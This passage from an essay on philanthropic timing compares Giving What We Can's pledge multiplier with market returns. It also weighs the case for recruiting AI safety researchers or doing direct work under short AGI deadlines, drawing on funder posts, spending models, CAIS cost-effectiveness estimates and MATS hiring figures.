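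The 2025 results fit Whitfield's view slightly better. Spending was about 23% higher than in 2024 and new lifetime pledges rose by 24%, so pledges per dollar barely changed. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only one year and EA as a whole was recovering at the same time. Spending will rise again in 2026, which should help show the marginal return. A commenter on Giving What We Can's *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* warned that the full effect might not appear before the 2028 report.

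### Comparing the multiplier with the market

A dollar invested at 5% takes about 40 years to become seven dollars. This comparison slightly favors the investment, because Giving What We Can discounts future donations, while the investor's seven dollars are undiscounted.

Whitfield's figures also imply a rough yearly return. Attributing all of the organisation's 2023–24 costs to new lifetime pledges, including the donations its staff could have made in other jobs, gives a cost of about $5,800 per pledge. After the adjustments for effectiveness and influence, a pledge produces about $1,460 in its first year, falling over time to around $680 a year. That is equivalent to 15–18% a year, depending on how soon the first donations arrive. The return would be higher if it included donations from people who haven't pledged, but the return on the next dollar spent would be much lower if Grilo's figure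 of 1.06 is right.

Unlike the gains on shares, this return doesn't compound, because the donations pay for things like bednets, which save lives but don't recruit more donors. If the world economy grows at 3%, pledgers would have to put about a fifth of their donations back into equally productive recruitment to pass Christiano's test for lasting growth. They would have to put back about a third to outgrow shares.

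A donor also can't decide when to give from a multiplier of 7 alone, because the timing depends on whether the multiplier will last. Giving What We Can estimated a multiplier of 30 for 2020–22, but its estimate later fell to 6. Changes in method explain part of the drop, but yearly costs also rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level while new lifetime pledges fell from around 1,200 a year to 700. If the return on an extra dollar moved in line with these averages, a donor who waited from 2021 to 2023 lost far more than the market could have paid, while one who waited from 2024 to 2025 gained by waiting.

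## AI safety hiring and the time left before advanced AI

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Some of its funders think they may have only a few years left to make a difference. If influence counts only until advanced AI arrives, the movement's eventual size matters much less than how many capable people are in place by then.

This changes what Tomasik's S-curve (1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, 50) implies. If a deadline falls in the fifth period, a head start of one period puts 24 people in place instead of 14. They will also have done a total of 51 person-periods of work by then, instead of 28. If the deadline comes after the curve has flattened, there will be 50 people with or without the head start.

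A deadline also weakens Christiano's argument for patience. If the deadline comes while the movement is still growing rapidly, a donor who waits a year gives up a year of rapid growth instead of ordinary growth.

### How much time recruiting needs

Recruiting takes time. Suppose an AI safety researcher has *H* years before a deadline, after which further work makes no difference. Working alone produces *H* years of work. If the researcher instead spends two years recruiting an equally productive colleague and both then work until the deadline, they produce 2(*H* − 2) years of work. Recruiting produces more work only if *H* is more than four. With three years left, it produces two years of work instead of three, but with ten years left, it produces 16 instead of ten.

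Recruiting someone is worthwhile if the time left is more than twice the time it takes to recruit them, so a recruit who takes six months is worthwhile with little more than a year left. If someone who takes two years to recruit would have done half as much good anyway, the threshold rises from four years to six. When there is more time, recruits can also recruit. If each new person takes two years, the best plan is to keep recruiting until four years remain and then switch to direct work. Starting with one person and ten years, this gives eight people working for four years each, or 32 years of work.

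A short deadline also weakens the case for saving, because money invested at 5% grows by only about 16% in three years. Direct work is therefore the best alternative to recruiting when little time is left.

The time left before advanced AI may be very short, according to two forecasts from November 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, the news site Digg reported. He means, roughly, an AI that can do the thinking a typical person can. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

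Neither forecast gives a value for *H*. People might still have influence after Minimal AGI arrives, and "a high risk" could mean many different probabilities. But anyone who finds the forecasts credible should give real weight to the possibility that the deadline is less than four years away, in which case spending two years on one recruit would be a mistake.

### When people are scarcer than money

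The illustration counts a worker's time, but funders mostly decide how to use money. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire Zabel (2022) argued that most projects she considered important lacked suitable people more than funding. Her team made grants to increase the number of people working on longtermist priorities, including AI safety. It committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021.

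Because people were scarce, the team began to prioritize saving its staff's and grantees' time over saving money. For example, Zabel compared scholarships with career advice from 80,000 Hours. Scholarships cost more per career change, but they take less time from people who could be doing other valuable work. She thought this could make scholarships a good use of money even though they achieved less per dollar.

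Her evidence came mainly from people already in the field. Enough of those whose work the team's advisers judged promising said that projects the team funded had helped them significantly. Some said so without being prompted about particular projects. But a survey of people who succeeded leaves out those who tried and left, and it can't show how many would have succeeded anyway. Some of the team's analysis was unpublished.

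Zabel believed that the best tenth of the grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, so the rise in spending is weak evidence of results. She said she would become much more pessimistic if the community's growth didn't pick up within a year or two. CEA's participation figures then fell in 2023 and 2024, although the FTX scandal makes the decline a poor test of her grants.

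The team later became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and Open Philanthropy reported that it had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. Coefficient Giving now lists capacity building as part of its work on AI. Its view of the shortage has hardly changed, and in a 2026 hiring notice it wrote that its "biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." It expected to give around $1 billion that year to reduce risks from AI and biological threats, and thought there were quite plausibly only a few years left to do the work.

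The funder was short of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), another recruitment post from its staff, predicts that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the post argues, the money would usually go unspent for another year. If so, earning a 5% return on that money achieves little, because the funder already can't spend the original sum.

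A commenter objected that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million, so he didn't see why the money had to wait. The reply was that some organisations wanted other funders, some extra spending fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, and staff didn't have time to check every new request. Both posts are job advertisements, so their writers have a reason to stress how much a new hire would achieve.

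As Coefficient Giving came to expect advanced AI sooner, it put more effort into identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them. It closed an open call for proposals so that staff could do this work, and it now invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects through *Project Tailwind*. Finding an experienced founder may add useful work much sooner than persuading a student to enter the field.

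### Models of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all of the EA community's money for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and invests the rest. The funder tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Skilled researchers count as part of the research stock, and community building can count as influence, so the model includes recruitment but doesn't separate it from direct work.

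The funder starts with $4 billion. Invested money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Returns to spending diminish quickly, so doubling research spending in a year raises that year's progress by only 23%. Influence fades by half in just under three years. The table shows the average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Difficulty" means how hard it is to make AGI go well.

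| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year, which is below the best rate in every case in the table. But Cook chose the inputs himself and sometimes spent only five minutes on one. He also based the funder's wealth partly on the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, which disappeared within weeks. In this model, a poorer funder should save more. Slower investment growth also lowers the best spending rate, though it stays above 3%. When Cook later allowed nearly all the inputs to vary, the best constant rate was 4–6%, still above actual spending but far below the 35% in the table.

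An alternative model from the same source better represents the choice between recruiting and direct work. The funder has a stock of people, skills, knowledge and trust that grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. The funder can use up some of this stock on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The funder should begin by using no more than about 3% of the stock each year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. As in the two-year illustration, the funder does most of the building first and most of the direct work near the deadline. But these plans start in 2022, and only about half the time between then and 2030 is left.

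### What student programmes produce

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned estimates of how much research various recruitment programmes lead to. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures results in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Research by more able people or on more relevant topics counts for more, and later research counts for less.

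In the simplest version of the model, a $200,000 programme serves ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then spend 58 years working on safety instead of an unrelated topic. The programme produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. The full model also accounts for differences in ability, topic, productivity and drop-out, and compares the programmes with paying researchers directly.

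| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |

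Two of the four recruitment programmes are competitive with hiring a scientist, while the other two do far worse. Most of the inputs are quick guesses by practitioners and CAIS staff, and the model covers only technical research. The Atlas Fellowship, for example, had broader aims, and CAIS had not discussed its inputs with the main organisers.

In the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because early work can do more to shape a young field. At that rate, research eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as research today. If the cost of research stays the same, a donor who invests at 5% for a year before funding research gets 16% less value than one who funds it now (1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84). According to the analysis, others might prefer later research, since some of the best safety work may need access to more advanced AI.

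A fixed deadline can matter more than this discount. The undergraduates in the simple example start work after two years, so a deadline three years away reduces the result from 58 research years per $1 million to one, and a deadline ten years away reduces it to eight. A scientist funded today could still finish the year's work before either deadline. In the full model, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates because it includes PhD students who will soon start their research careers.

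### Applicants, jobs and supervisors

AI safety is still a small field. Organisations working on it had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, including about 600 in technical roles. This rough count misses many people at universities and elsewhere. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

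Yet many more people want to enter the field than it can train. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made offers to 126 applicants (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Another 63 went on the waiting list. MATS has since moved to three programmes a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

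MATS budgeted a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing for each fellow in its 12-week summer programme. It also paid for housing, meals and travel, and assigned each fellow a research manager. It reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. If we assume, purely for illustration, that half of those alumni would have done so anyway, the stipend and computing alone cost $67,500 for each extra person in the field.

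That share is the main unknown. In an alumni survey from late 2025, at least 83% of respondents in every cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. MATS also selects applicants who already have good prospects. Comparing people who received offers with those on the waiting list would give a better idea of how much the programme adds.

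Graduates then face a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lacked senior researchers who could mentor juniors. Even organisations with money to spend therefore hired mainly people who needed little supervision. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says research manager and executive roles are also hard to fill. It notes that good research managers don't need to be great researchers, so some could come from project management or coaching.

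Slow hiring makes the shortage worse. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews with job seekers, employers and talent specialists. It reports that one post drew 670 applications, while other roles stayed empty for months. One experienced candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Eight months is more than a fifth of a three-year deadline. Most of the job seekers volunteered after reading an earlier article by the same project, so their experiences may be worse than average.

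The number of junior applicants therefore does not limit the field. An extra junior recruit will often take a place that another good applicant would have filled, so the gain is only the difference between the two. Someone who can supervise five juniors adds much more. Recruitment money will probably achieve most if it brings in experienced managers and founders, who can also start sooner.

### If there is more time, or AI does the research

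The short forecasts could easily be wrong, and even a modest chance of a late deadline can favour recruiting. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there is a 65% chance of having one year left and a 35% chance of having ten. Working alone produces 4.15 years of work on average. Spending two years on a recruit produces nothing in the short case and 16 years of work in the long one, for an average of 5.6. Recruiting produces more on average as long as the later deadline is more than about six years away. This calculation values a year of work equally in both cases, but a year may be worth more if AI arrives early and few people are ready.

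AI may also take over work the recruits would have done. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement. They had found that senior engineers catch bad code written by AI, while juniors often accept it. A student recruit may therefore finish training just as demand for entry-level skills falls.

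If AI systems can do useful safety research, a funder could save money now and pay for that research later. Cook and Corlouer considered a case in which funders get a warning shortly before AGI arrives. They assumed that doubling spending would then add only about 3.5% to research progress, but suggested using a much higher return on spending if capable AI tools will be available by then. In that case, money could replace some of the recruits, although people would still need to decide what research to run and whether to trust the results.

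Investments tied to AI could also return far more than 5% a year. An investment that doubles in three years earns 26% a year, more than any recruitment programme can reliably return. Many AI safety funders already hold such investments. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors such as Moskovitz depend heavily on AI's success, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's AI, Claude, but would have guessed higher.

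In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that the next $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings. Chen notes that Anthropic has since gone public. If most of that money arrives, each dollar a smaller donor saves for later will matter less, because billions of other dollars will be available for the same few projects and supervisors.
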